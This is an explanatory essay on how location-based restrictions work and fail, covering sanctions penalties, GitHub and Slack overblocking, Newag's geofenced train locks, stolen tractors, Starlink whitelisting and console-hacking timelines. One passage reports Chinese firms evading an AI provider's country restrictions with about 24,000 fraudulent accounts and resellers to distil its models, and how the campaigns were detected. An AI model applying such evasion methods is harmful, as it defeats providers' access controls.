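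Exodus makes a cryptocurrency wallet, a program that stores the keys to digital money and lets users trade on outside exchanges. Between October 2017 and January 2019, its support staff helped users on 254 occasions after the users said they were in Iran. The company's terms of use banned the wallet in Iran, but for much of that period nothing enforced the ban, according to OFAC (2025). In the spring of 2018, one exchange began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and Exodus's chief executive told colleagues that the exchange was probably complying with sanctions. On 12 occasions, support staff explained this to Iranian customers and still recommended a VPN, as they routinely did for customers elsewhere.

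Those 12 conversations made up most of the penalty. OFAC treated them as egregious and charged the maximum for each, while the other 242 cost $1,000 apiece:

12 × $377,700 + 242 × $1,000 = $4,774,400

After a 35% reduction for cooperation and other factors, Exodus agreed in December 2025 to pay $3,103,360, or about $12,200 for each time its staff helped someone in Iran. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, had settled three months earlier for $750,000 over more than 17,000 transactions with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, according to Willkie (2025). That is about $44 a transaction. ShapeShift had closed by then, which helped its case, and OFAC had also found that its conduct was not egregious.

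| Company | Settled | Legal maximum | OFAC settlement | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July 2020 | $1,038,206,212 | $134,523 | 0.01% |
| SAP | April 2021 | $56,025,470 | $2,132,174 | 3.8% |
| Microsoft | April 2023 | $404,646,122 | $2,980,266 | 0.7% |
| Exodus | December 2025 | about $95.9 million | $3,103,360 | 3.2% |

The maximum penalty for Exodus is 254 times $377,700, or about $95.9 million. The penalties Amazon, SAP and Microsoft paid were small for companies of their size, but all three reported themselves, so the amounts do not show what a company would pay if it hid the same conduct.

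### Users blocked by mistake

Companies that fear penalties may refuse people they are allowed to serve. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran and other sanctioned places, including some who had only visited. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria in July 2019. Owners could still use public projects but lost access to private ones and to paid features. Anatoliy Kashkin, a developer in Crimea, also lost the personal website he kept there. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company restricted accounts based on location, not nationality, and did not believe the law let it warn users beforehand. Users could recover private code by making it public, but this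 was little help if the code was confidential.

Users whose location GitHub got wrong could appeal, but they had to prove where they lived. In March 2020 GitHub also cut off Aurelia, an open-source programming project. It restored the project after Aurelia's founder complained publicly, and GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, apologised. Less prominent users could not expect the chief executive to notice their cases.

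The refusal threshold for betting companies, *m* / (*L* + *m*), helps explain these mistakes. If refusing an honest customer (*m*) costs $10 and the company expects to pay ShapeShift's $44 for each forbidden customer (*L*), it should refuse anyone whose chance of being in a sanctioned place is above 10 / 54, or 19%. If it expects to pay Exodus's $12,200, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Both figures come from companies that OFAC caught, so the expected cost for a typical company is lower, but a free account is worth so little that even a small risk can justify closing it.

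GitHub resolved the problem for Iran by getting a licence from OFAC, which can permit activity that sanctions would otherwise ban. In January 2021, after two years of effort, GitHub announced that the licence allowed it to offer Iranian developers its full service.

### Western software in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western software companies stopped selling there, including some whose products were not yet under sanctions. Microsoft, SAP, Oracle, Adobe and Autodesk all suspended new sales in March. Governments later made part of the withdrawal compulsory. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies, and in September 2024 an American ban on related cloud and support services took effect.

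The effect depended on how much a product relied on continuing service from its maker. Russian companies could not renew many subscriptions, get official support or, from 2024, keep using some of Microsoft's cloud products. But installed copies of Windows kept working and receiving security updates. In June 2022 Microsoft's Windows download pages stopped working for visitors with Russian IP addresses, though they could still reach the pages through a VPN.

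Resellers filled part of the gap by buying licences through companies in other countries. Russia legalised parallel imports of many branded goods in March 2022, which helped traders bring in computers and boxed products but could not make a foreign server accept a licence. Some users turned to unofficial activation tools, which had circulated long before the war and make a program behave as if its owner had paid. Microsoft can refuse to activate a key, and it had already deactivated the keys of the sanctioned customers in its OFAC case, but deactivating a key has no effect on tools that bypass activation.

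There is little evidence of lasting harm. Businesses moved to Russian products, such as 1C's accounting software, and in the autumn of 2022 Aeroflot moved its bookings from the American company Sabre to a Russian system without grounding its fleet. Replacing foreign software was expensive and slow, however. The government ordered operators of critical infrastructure to stop using it by January 2025, and many had not finished by then, which suggests that the old programs still worked and were hard to replace.

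The effect of losing software is also hard to separate from other disruptions to Russian technology companies. They lost easy access to foreign hardware at the same time, and Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce, had left the country. The most likely long-term damage is to companies that rely on specialised engineering tools with few substitutes and are stuck with ageing versions, but these companies have little reason to publicise their difficulties.

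### AI services and false accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their AI models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. For China this goes beyond what sanctions law requires, since the law does not generally forbid American companies from serving ordinary Chinese customers. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that it would block API access from unsupported countries from 9 July. Customers in China could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service at the time, so their access depended partly on which company sold it.

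In September 2025, Anthropic extended its exclusion to any business more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, even if the business was elsewhere. This resembles OFAC's ownership rule and has the same weakness that Microsoft encountered in Russia, because the seller has to find out who owns the customer and an IP address does not show that.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they were collecting answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, few enough to look like an ordinary customer's. Some of the access came through commercial resellers, which ran many accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic said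 it found the campaigns by looking for accounts that behaved alike or shared payment details. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that people linked to DeepSeek had been evading its restrictions too.

These accusations come from competitors and cover only the accounts that the companies detected. They do show how an online service differs from installed software, since Anthropic could close accounts as soon as it identified them but could not take back the answers it had already supplied.

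### Renting restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent time on chips that it could not legally import. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company owned the chips and leased out the computing power. A location check would have correctly placed them in Indonesia.

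American export rules apply to goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated computing time as a service outside those rules. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover most commercial rentals.

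The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the department regulate these rentals. Congress had not enacted it by early December. On 17 November the department said it would instead restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business".

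Restricting shipments doesn't require knowing who is using a chip, but it also affects Malaysian customers with no connection to China and does nothing about chips already shipped. A rule on rentals would be more precise, because the data centre controls every login and can refuse a customer, as a betting site can refuse a bet. But the data centre would have to identify customers who hide behind subsidiaries and resellers, and foreign data centres would lose revenue by refusing them. SAP had the same conflict of interest and ignored its auditors for nine years.

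### When the seller is bound and the user is not

OFAC can punish SAP but can do very little to a factory manager in Iran who uses SAP's software. The rules therefore reward companies for making a serious effort to block such users, even if determined ones still get in through a VPN or a foreign subsidiary. A company with good controls may be in little legal danger, so its compliance record is poor evidence of how much access a sanctioned country has lost.

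In the Exodus case, the block did not keep out every Iranian user, since some returned through VPNs. But it forced them to ask for help, and the support staff's replies gave OFAC written proof that Exodus knew what it was doing. Without the block, the same customers would have traded unnoticed. A seller that wants to avoid trouble will refuse to help blocked users get back in. Users who depend on the seller for updates, support or computing power then have to find an intermediary willing to take the risk, while those who need nothing more from it can keep using what they already have.

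## Trains, tractors and satellite terminals that lock by place

A train or tractor with a satellite receiver can measure its own position, whereas a software company has to infer where its customers are. Location has caused such machines to stop working during a Polish repair dispute, after a theft from a Ukrainian farm dealer, and on the front line of the war in Ukraine. The locks differed in how much they relied on a connection to an outside network.

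### Newag trains in rival workshops

Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia in south-western Poland, runs eleven Impuls electric trains built by the Polish company Newag. The trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres, and in 2021 the railway invited bids for the work. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won with a bid of about $5.5 million, about $750,000 less than Newag's, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023).

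In the spring of 2022 SPS reassembled the first train, but it would not move. The on-board computer showed the train as ready, but the inverters, which feed the motors, supplied no voltage. A second train failed in the same way. Newag blamed a "safety system" that its 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions did not mention. SPS was incurring penalties of more than $1,000 a day for a train stuck in its workshop. With six of its longest trains out of service, the railway cut its timetable, and passengers crowded into shorter trains.

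Someone at SPS searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions. Three of its members copied the memory of computers from working and stalled trains and compared the copies. After roughly two months they found a set of stored values that let a train run. By then the railway was about to cancel the contract. They started a train at 8:42 on the morning the railway's managers were due to visit.

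Dragon Sector needed several more months to work out why the trains had stopped. One version of the software contained the coordinates of seven rectangles, each around a railway workshop. The first covers part of a site in Bydgoszcz that belongs to Pesa, a rival manufacturer. It spans 0.00037 degrees of latitude and 0.00826 degrees of longitude. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, and a degree of longitude that far north is about 67, so the rectangle measures

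0.00037 × 111 = 0.04 km by 0.00826 × 67 = 0.55 km

That is a strip 40 metres wide and 550 metres long. A train that spent at least ten days inside one of the rectangles would not start again. SPS's contract allowed 60 working days for each train, so an overhaul would nearly always trigger the lock, but a short visit would not. One rectangle surrounds one of Newag's own workshops, but the software applied it only if an extra setting was on, presumably for testing.

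Other trains had locks that did not depend on location. Some locked after standing still for a set time, which could also disable a train parked in a siding. Adding coordinates confined the lock to workshops. Another lock was triggered by the serial number of a replaced part, and one train was programmed to fail after a million kilometres.

One lock depended on the date, and its programmer had made a mistake. The train reported a broken compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The railway had scheduled an overhaul for November 2021, so the programmer probably meant "any time from 21 November 2021". But the computer tested each number separately. The train went in for its overhaul early and came back in January 2022, when the month was 1, so the lock did not trigger. It ran normally until 21 November 2022. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) identifies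 the train as 31WE-015 and reports that it recovers on 1 December, stops again on 21 December and recovers on 1 January. It is therefore out of action for 21 days a year.

All these locks worked without any message from outside the train. One train's computer reported to a mobile modem whether the lock was on, but removing the modem affected nothing else.

Anyone who knew how could easily undo a lock. On some trains, pressing a sequence of buttons in the cab was enough, until a software update removed that option after the press reported SPS's success. In *We've not been trained for this*, a December 2024 talk summary by members of Dragon Sector, q3k says railways told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took ten minutes.

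Dragon Sector then built a tool that cleared the locks, and other railways used it. The team found undocumented features in 24 of the 29 trains it examined. The tool changed stored settings but not the software, because a train with altered software would have needed a new safety certificate before it could carry passengers. The date lock on 31WE-015 was part of the software, so the certification requirement kept the team from removing it.

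### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag has always denied building in any lock. In its 2025 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), it argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reliability record that helps it sell new trains. It blames SPS for taking on the overhaul without a licence for the control software. The argument about motive is somewhat persuasive for the company as a whole, but less so for a contract that Newag had just lost on price.

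Newag has changed its account of where the locks came from. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and mentioned a theory that the hackers' own changes had made the trains "go crazy". But the trains had stalled before SPS hired any hackers, and Newag states in its copyright suit, which reached court in August 2024, that Dragon Sector installed no modified software.

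Woźniak, who sides with the researchers, thinks the reason for the change is legal. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in the Top System case that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag now argues that Dragon Sector only changed a stored value, which corrected no error, so it had no right to decompile the software. The white paper adds that neither SPS nor the railway lawfully held the software.

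Newag's white paper also says that the hackers knew they were infringing copyright because the train displayed a warning. Woźniak asked what triggered the warning, and the spokesman replied that Newag did not know because it was not the author. The warning seems to have appeared when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days, and one of the locks uses the same limit. The display and the controller are separate systems, so it is hard to explain why both use the same number if nobody planned the lock.

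Several authorities have looked into the case without settling it.

- **Competition office.** By Newag's account, the office declined to open a case in 2022 and called the matter a civil dispute. It has since begun a preliminary inquiry into the company's market practices.
- **Rail regulator.** It said that it was not the competent body and that service conditions were for the buyer to set in its contract, according to Radio Kraków.
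- **Prosecutors in Kraków.** They are investigating whether someone deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, as the acting national prosecutor, Bilewicz (2024), told parliament. A year later Myrcha (2025), a state secretary at the justice ministry, wrote that finding who had introduced the restrictions was one of the inquiry's main aims.

Newag sued the people who had exposed the locks. By March 2026 it was claiming more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for breach of copyright and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, partly for damage to its reputation, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The defendants included SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector, and neither court had ruled. SPS had already faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5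 million) over the stalled trains, according to Rollingstock World.

### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks they emptied Agrotek's John Deere dealership there, according to CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They started with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, partly on Russian military transport.

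Modern farm machines use a satellite receiver to steer in straight lines and a mobile connection to report their position and condition to the owner or dealer. The dealership could therefore follow its stock across the border, and last located it at the village of Zakhan Yurt, according to Farm Equipment (2022). It also had the machines locked remotely, so they would not start when the thieves tried to use them.

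This lock needed a live connection at least once, to deliver the order to stop. After that, the machine stayed locked without one, and only the dealer or the manufacturer could easily unlock it. The dealer had not yet sold the machines, so the lock harmed no legitimate user, but the dealer did not get them back.

Nobody has shown publicly what happened to the machines afterwards. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to get past the lock, and that the machines would be worth something as spare parts. DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) said they would be useless "barring some serious software hacking". Farmers in the United States had already bought cracked copies of Deere's service software, some of it from Ukraine, because Deere had long restricted who could repair its machines. A workshop with such software and physical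 access to the stolen machines would have had a reasonable chance of reviving at least some of them.

The evidence for the whole episode is also thin. DW, DTN and Farm Equipment all repeated CNN's report, which relied on one contact in Melitopol whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The theft fits a wider pattern of looting in the occupied area, but the claim that the lock worked comes from the side that lost the machines.

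### Starlink terminals on both sides of the front

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. A customer needs a flat antenna, called a terminal, and an active account. The satellites have to aim their beams at the terminal, so SpaceX knows roughly where it is. The company can therefore refuse service in particular areas without relying on the terminal to enforce the decision.

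Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but limits on coverage have sometimes hindered its operations. That year Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the sea around Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in an act of war.

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia and blocks it there. But Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were inside the area SpaceX covered for Ukraine. In 2024 reports emerged that they were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. TechSpot (2026) writes that thousands came through the black market in Central Asia. A terminal that got no service inside Russia started working as it approached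 the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian news site. The area limit could not distinguish between two armies a few hundred metres apart, and SpaceX could not turn off service along the whole front without cutting off Ukraine.

Russia's use of the terminals became more dangerous at the end of 2025, when its forces began fitting them to attack drones that could reach targets 80 kilometres behind the lines. A satellite link is much harder to jam than an ordinary radio link and lets the operator steer the drone until it hits. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) dates an intensified Russian campaign against Ukrainian supply lines to January 2026, after Russia had begun fitting the terminals in large numbers.

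Ukraine and SpaceX responded in two stages within days of each other. By 31 January they had introduced a speed limit that cut the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider. This was a quick way to stop fast drones without cutting off soldiers in trenches. It did not affect slower terminals on the ground, and it would also have cut off Ukrainian terminals on fast drones or vehicles.

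On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals and said SpaceX would disconnect every other terminal in the country. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, while civilians and companies used public service centres or a government website. The list made a terminal's access depend on approval instead of location.

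Late on 4 February, Russian military bloggers reported that terminals had gone down along the whole front. One claimed that almost 90% of units had lost satellite internet, according to Charter 97's *Starlink Terminals Were Massively Disconnected From Russian Military In Ukraine* (2026). Fedorov confirmed the next day that the block was working.

The new list also affected Ukrainians. Hundreds of thousands of terminals needed checking, according to Nasha Niva, and they had reached their users by many routes. The Russian blogger Vladimir Romanov wrote on the first night that the Ukrainian side had lost its connections too. An adviser to Fedorov known as "Flash" acknowledged that Ukrainian units that had not submitted their lists in time were having trouble, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. Nobody seems to have published how many units lost service or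 for how long.

Flash called the effect on Russian command a catastrophe. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that Russia was attacking less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Between 11 and 15 February, Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres, about 40 a day, which Euromaidan Press attributes to the outage. The timing fits that explanation, but Ukraine was also choosing where and when to counterattack, so we can't say how much of that ground it would have retaken anyway.

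Russia's defence ministry did not dispute that the Starlink terminals were off, but said in mid-February that two weeks without Starlink had not affected its drone units. That claim angered Russian war bloggers, according to blue News (2026).

Russian units went back to radios and field cables, which are easier to intercept or cut, according to *Russian forces lose Starlink access* (2026) from B2B News, a New Zealand business site with no evident sources of its own at the front. The article also reports that Ukrainian volunteers ran a phishing operation on Telegram to exploit the Russians' loss of access. The list of registered terminals has the same weak point as a phone carrier's unlocking records. If a willing Ukrainian registered a Russian unit's terminal, the unit would look legitimate until someone noticed. But SpaceX can disconnect that terminal as soon as Ukraine identifies it.

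### What happens when the signal stops

Russian troops had used smuggled terminals for about two years before SpaceX shut them out, and the shutdown took less than a week. Most of the delay came from deciding whom to disconnect and agreeing to do it. SPS, by contrast, had a train running again about two months after hiring Dragon Sector, even though Newag gave no help and the team started with no documentation of the train's computer.

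Starlink terminals and tractors differ mostly in what they can do without a connection. A Starlink terminal is useless offline, so its user gains nothing by hiding it from SpaceX. A tractor, like a smuggled AI chip, still works offline, so a thief who removed the modem before the lock order arrived would keep a working machine. The dealership in Melitopol managed to lock its stolen machines partly because the thieves apparently did not know this was possible, but anyone who read the news in May 2022 now knows.

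A machine that stops whenever approval is missing also makes honest users prove that they are allowed to use it. Ukraine could ask hundreds of thousands of people to register within days because it was at war and they had an obvious reason to cooperate. Even so, some of its own soldiers lost their connection during the fighting.

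## How long the locks held

It took two months to get a Newag train moving, counted from the day SPS hired Dragon Sector, while the Xbox One's twelve years are counted from the first sale to a conference talk. Before averaging such figures, we have to decide which event counts as the break.

### Four dates for one break

People call a lock broken at four different moments:

1. The first private break, when someone gets past the protection and keeps the method secret.
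2. The first public break, when someone publishes the method or proves to outsiders that it works.
3. The first cheap method, when an ordinary owner can repeat the break for less than he gains from it.
4. Widespread use, when a large share of owners have done it.

How long the Xbox 360's locks held depends on which break counts. The console went on sale in November 2005. DeBusschere and McCambridge's *Modern Game Console Exploitation* dates the disclosure of the *King Kong* flaw to 16 November 2006, so the first public break took 12 months. But by the time most hackers knew about the flaw, Microsoft had already fixed it on every console that went online. The timing attack came in August 2007, after 21 months, and let many more owners return to the flawed version. In August 2009 Microsoft blocked that route by overwriting the first stage of the boot software, an update that ruined about one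 console in a thousand. The Reset Glitch Hack, which worked on nearly every model, arrived in August 2011, after 69 months. Owners who only wanted to play copied discs could do so from 2006, because hackers had modified the disc drive.

The date the PlayStation 3's lock failed also depends on which hack is counted. George Hotz announced in January 2010 that he had broken it, by his own count three years, two months and 11 days after its launch, according to LinuxSecurity's *PS3 Hack by GeoHot*. At first he kept the details to himself so that Sony could not respond. He told The Register that his method took about 15 minutes to run and often failed (*Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open*, 2010). PSJailbreak, a device that owners could buy and plug in, appeared that August, 45 months after launch. In December, 49 months after launch, fail0verflow revealed how to calculate the signing keys.

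Private breaks are the hardest to put a date on. In November 2021, a year after the PlayStation 5 went on sale, fail0verflow claimed to have root keys that decrypted the console's firmware, according to The Verge's *A pair of PS5 hacks could be the first steps towards jailbreaking* (2021). The boot ROM keys that someone published at the end of 2025 may be the same ones, in which case the private break came four years before the public one. TechSpot described the 2026 attack on the Xbox One as the "first public, reproducible breach" of its hardware defences, so there may have been an earlier one that nobody announced.

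### Twelve devices and their median

The best-known comparison comes from Michael Steil, who worked on the project to run Linux on the first Xbox. He presented a table of hacked devices during a talk by Felix Domke, one of the Xbox 360's hackers, at the Chaos Communication Congress in 2007, and argued that anyone who locks down a system will eventually see it hacked. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, brought the table up to date, and so did bushing and colleagues in fail0verflow's talk that December. Sorted by time, it looks like this:

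| Device | Year | Protection | Time to first hack | Hackers' aim | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | Signed, encrypted software | 1 day | Own software | Piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed, encrypted software | 11 days | Own software, SIM unlocking | Piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
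| PSP (Sony handheld) | 2004 | Signed software | 2 months | Own software | Piracy |
| dbox2 (German TV receiver) | 2000 | Signed operating system | 3 months | Linux | Free pay TV |
| Xbox | 2001 | Signed, encrypted software | 4 months | Linux, own software | Piracy |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed, encrypted software | 6 months | Own software | Piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux | None |
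| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Own software | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | As Xbox, plus hypervisor, fuses and encrypted memory | 12 months | Linux, own software | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | As Xbox, plus hypervisor, fuses and isolated processor | 4 years | Own software, piracy | Piracy |

The table gives no time for the PlayStation 2. The median for the other twelve is three and a half months, or four without the iPad. The average is more than eight months because the PlayStation 3 accounts for nearly half of the total.

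These times are approximate. Steil gave the iPhone a month in his 2007 version and 11 days in the later one. Schulz and Wagner (2008) say in *Outlaw Community Innovations* that hackers defeated the first Xbox's security by the end of 2001. The console went on sale that November, so its security would have lasted six weeks instead of four months. That change alone would lower the median to two and a half months.

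Some rows also record hacks that built on those in other rows. The iPad ran much the same system as the iPhone, which hackers had been studying for almost three years. Hotz said each new version of the iPhone's software was easy to decrypt because hackers already had a way into the old one. DeBusschere and McCambridge say the Wii's protection fell so quickly because it was almost identical to the GameCube's. The one-day and one-month times therefore measure how long hackers took to reuse earlier work.

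The table stops in 2010. Four later consoles can extend it, though each only in part:

| Console | On sale | Public break | Time | Why it is partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | March 2017 | Boot ROM flaw, April 2018 | 13 months | Affects only consoles made before Nintendo's correction |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Operating system, by 2017 | About 4 years at most | Sony could repair the flaws, and no public break reaches the hardware |
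| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | Boot ROM keys, end of 2025 | About 5 years | Keys are unconfirmed and do not unlock the console by themselves |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Boot ROM, March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Works only on the 2013 model; hobbyists copied games from 2024 |

The PlayStation 5's lock would have held for less time under Steil's looser standard, which counts a lock as broken once people can run their own software on the console. Hackers had already got into its browser and the core of its operating system through flaws that Sony could easily patch, according to Outlook Respawn's *Why the PS5 BootROM Leak Is a Major Blow to Sony's Security*.

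With all sixteen devices, the median rises to nine months. The exact dates for the four additions make no difference as long as each console's lock lasted at least a year. The iPod's date matters more, because if its lock was broken within four months of release, the median would be only five months.

### Do hackers come for freedom and pirates follow?

Steil attributes the pattern to hackers wanting to run Linux or their own programs, with piracy following once the lock is open. He says none of the hacks in the 2007 table was done to play copied games. If he is right, a maker can delay an attack by giving hobbyists some of what they want, as Microsoft may have done with the Xbox One's developer mode.

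People who had taken part in the hacking disputed this in the comments under his article. One, posting as John, said that he had written such a hack for piracy, and that its features for blocking copied games were there only to protect against lawsuits. He added that one of the first Xbox hacks had circulated privately as a tool for loading copied games before its makers released it as a Linux loader. Domke replied that piracy had motivated some hacks, including the one on the Xbox 360's disc drive, but that the people who made the first break usually had no interest in money, and that others later sold products based on their work. John was anonymous, and Domke was defending his friends and himself.

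The aims in the table are also judgments by Steil and fail0verflow. Steil lists piracy as the reason people hacked the PlayStation 3 and homemade software as the side effect. The fail0verflow group, which helped hack the console, put homemade software first.

Schulz and Wagner have better evidence on ordinary users. In March and April 2005 they surveyed visitors to two websites for people who modified the first Xbox, and received 2,256 responses. They separated the fifth of respondents who had written unauthorised software from those who only used it.

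| | Wrote software | Only used it |
|---|---|---|
| The fun of hacking was an important reason | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| Playing pirated games was an important reason | 57.8% | 66.1% |

Respondents owned about 53 games on average, of which 13 were originals and the rest copies. Almost 95% had installed a media player written by hobbyists, and 36% had installed Linux. One of the two websites belonged to the Xbox Linux project, so the Linux figure probably exceeds the share among all owners of modified consoles.

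The survey casts doubt on the idea that piracy was a side effect for users, since most of them wanted it from the start. It is much weaker evidence about the people who break locks, because only 22% of the software writers had worked on security tools and the survey took place more than three years after the Xbox was first hacked. Steil could be right about the few people who find flaws, and so determine how long a lock lasts, but wrong about the thousands who use those flaws and create the market for modchips.

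Piracy was less common on phones. The analytics company Pinch Media estimated in 2009 that about 38% of people with jailbroken iPhones, which run software Apple has not approved, used pirated apps (AppAdvice, *How Bad Is Piracy In The App Store?*, 2009).

### Why the PlayStation 3 fell when it did

The PlayStation 3 is Steil's best example. From launch, Sony let owners install Linux on it through a feature called OtherOS. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the feature, and in April 2010 an update that owners needed to stay online removed it from older consoles. PSJailbreak appeared 11 months after the slim model. The fail0verflow group said it acted because Sony removed Linux, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. In its slides, the group counted 12 months from the removal to the hack. Steil thought the console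 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept the feature.

The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks. PSJailbreak came 45 months after the launch, and the slim model had been on sale for the last 11 of them. If Linux had made no difference and the break was equally likely in any of those months, the chance that it would fall after the removal was

11 / 45 = 24%

or about one in four.

Hotz complicates the story too. He told The Register that he had spent five weeks on the PlayStation 3, so he started about three months after the slim model appeared. Steil told a commenter that Hotz had been looking for holes that would also work on the slim model. But the reason Hotz gave The Register was that breaking the console was "a win for me just to do it". He also used OtherOS to prepare his attack, and Sony removed it from older consoles only after he had shown that it could be used to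 break in. Linux may have meant that fewer people wanted to attack the console, while making the attack easier for those who still did.

Money is another possible cause. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity*, Rob Fahey argues that people had tried to break the PlayStation 3 long before Sony removed Linux, because modchips were a large business. He thinks the most talented hackers stayed away while Linux was available, and the people hoping to sell products lacked the skill to break the console without them. PSJailbreak only partly fits this theory. A company found the flaw and sold the device, and hobbyists copied it afterwards, which Steil admits reversed the usual order. He suggests that Hotz's earlier work may have helped the company. Another commenter doubted that anyone could have developed the product in the four months after April 2010. If so, work began before Sony's update, but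 possibly after the slim model came out.

Hotz credited Sony's engineers with putting all of the console's protection in place at launch instead of adding it gradually as Apple did. But their design included the repeated number that exposed the signing keys. This elementary mistake probably went undiscovered for four years partly because few skilled people were looking for it.

Fahey estimates that OtherOS gave Sony "a four year grace period without piracy". A tiny fraction of owners used it, and many of them probably bought no games, so Sony may have lost money on them. That loss would have been small compared with the value of four years without piracy, but nobody can say how much of that time was due to OtherOS.

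### Breaks that nobody sees and devices that nobody attacks

Both tables list the time until someone announced a break, so some locks failed earlier than the tables suggest. A hacker who sells copied games, or a company that sells decryption software, has good reason to keep a break secret. The error could be days or years, and is probably largest for devices where a secret method is worth the most.

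A device can also last because nobody tries to break it. Steil says hackers ignored the GameCube until they had finished with the more powerful Xbox, which came out at about the same time. The GameCube's weak protection therefore lasted as long as the Xbox 360's much stronger system. He claims only that every popular locked device eventually gets hacked, which is hard to disprove because a device that survives may not have been popular enough. DeBusschere and McCambridge thought interest in hacking the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 was low because players valued online games, the work took more expertise, and homemade software could not compete with commercial games.

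TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) states that many attempts to hack the console failed over more than a decade, but there seems to be no public record of them.

However, makers have improved their locks, and twelve of the sixteen devices date from 2010 or earlier, so even the nine-month median may be far too short for a new device from a careful company. In 2007 Steil thought devices were being broken faster because more people had become interested in hacking, but later consoles took longer to break. The tables also leave out devices that nobody has publicly broken, such as the Xbox One S, which has been in use since 2016.

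### How many devices owners altered

For a company or government that cares about a whole fleet of devices, the share that people have altered matters more than when the first one was altered. Few makers publish this figure, but some estimates exist.

At the end of 2010, Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis, and bushing and colleagues counted a million users of the Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unauthorised software:

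1 million / 73 million = 1.4%

That leaves out owners who had only fitted a chip to play copied discs, so the true share was higher. But 41% of Wiis had the boot flaw that Nintendo could not repair, and most of their owners evidently never used it. The press estimated that Microsoft banned 600,000 to a million Xbox 360s in November 2009, roughly 2% or 3% of the 35 million or so it had sold. That figure excludes consoles that never went online.

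iPhones reached a higher share. Jay Freeman, who created Cydia, the main app store for jailbroken phones, said in 2012 that it was on 6% to 12% of Apple's mobile devices at any given time, according to Cult of Mac's *Cydia Paid $8 Million To Jailbreak Devs Last Year* (2012). He was quoting a 2010 study by Flurry, another analytics company.

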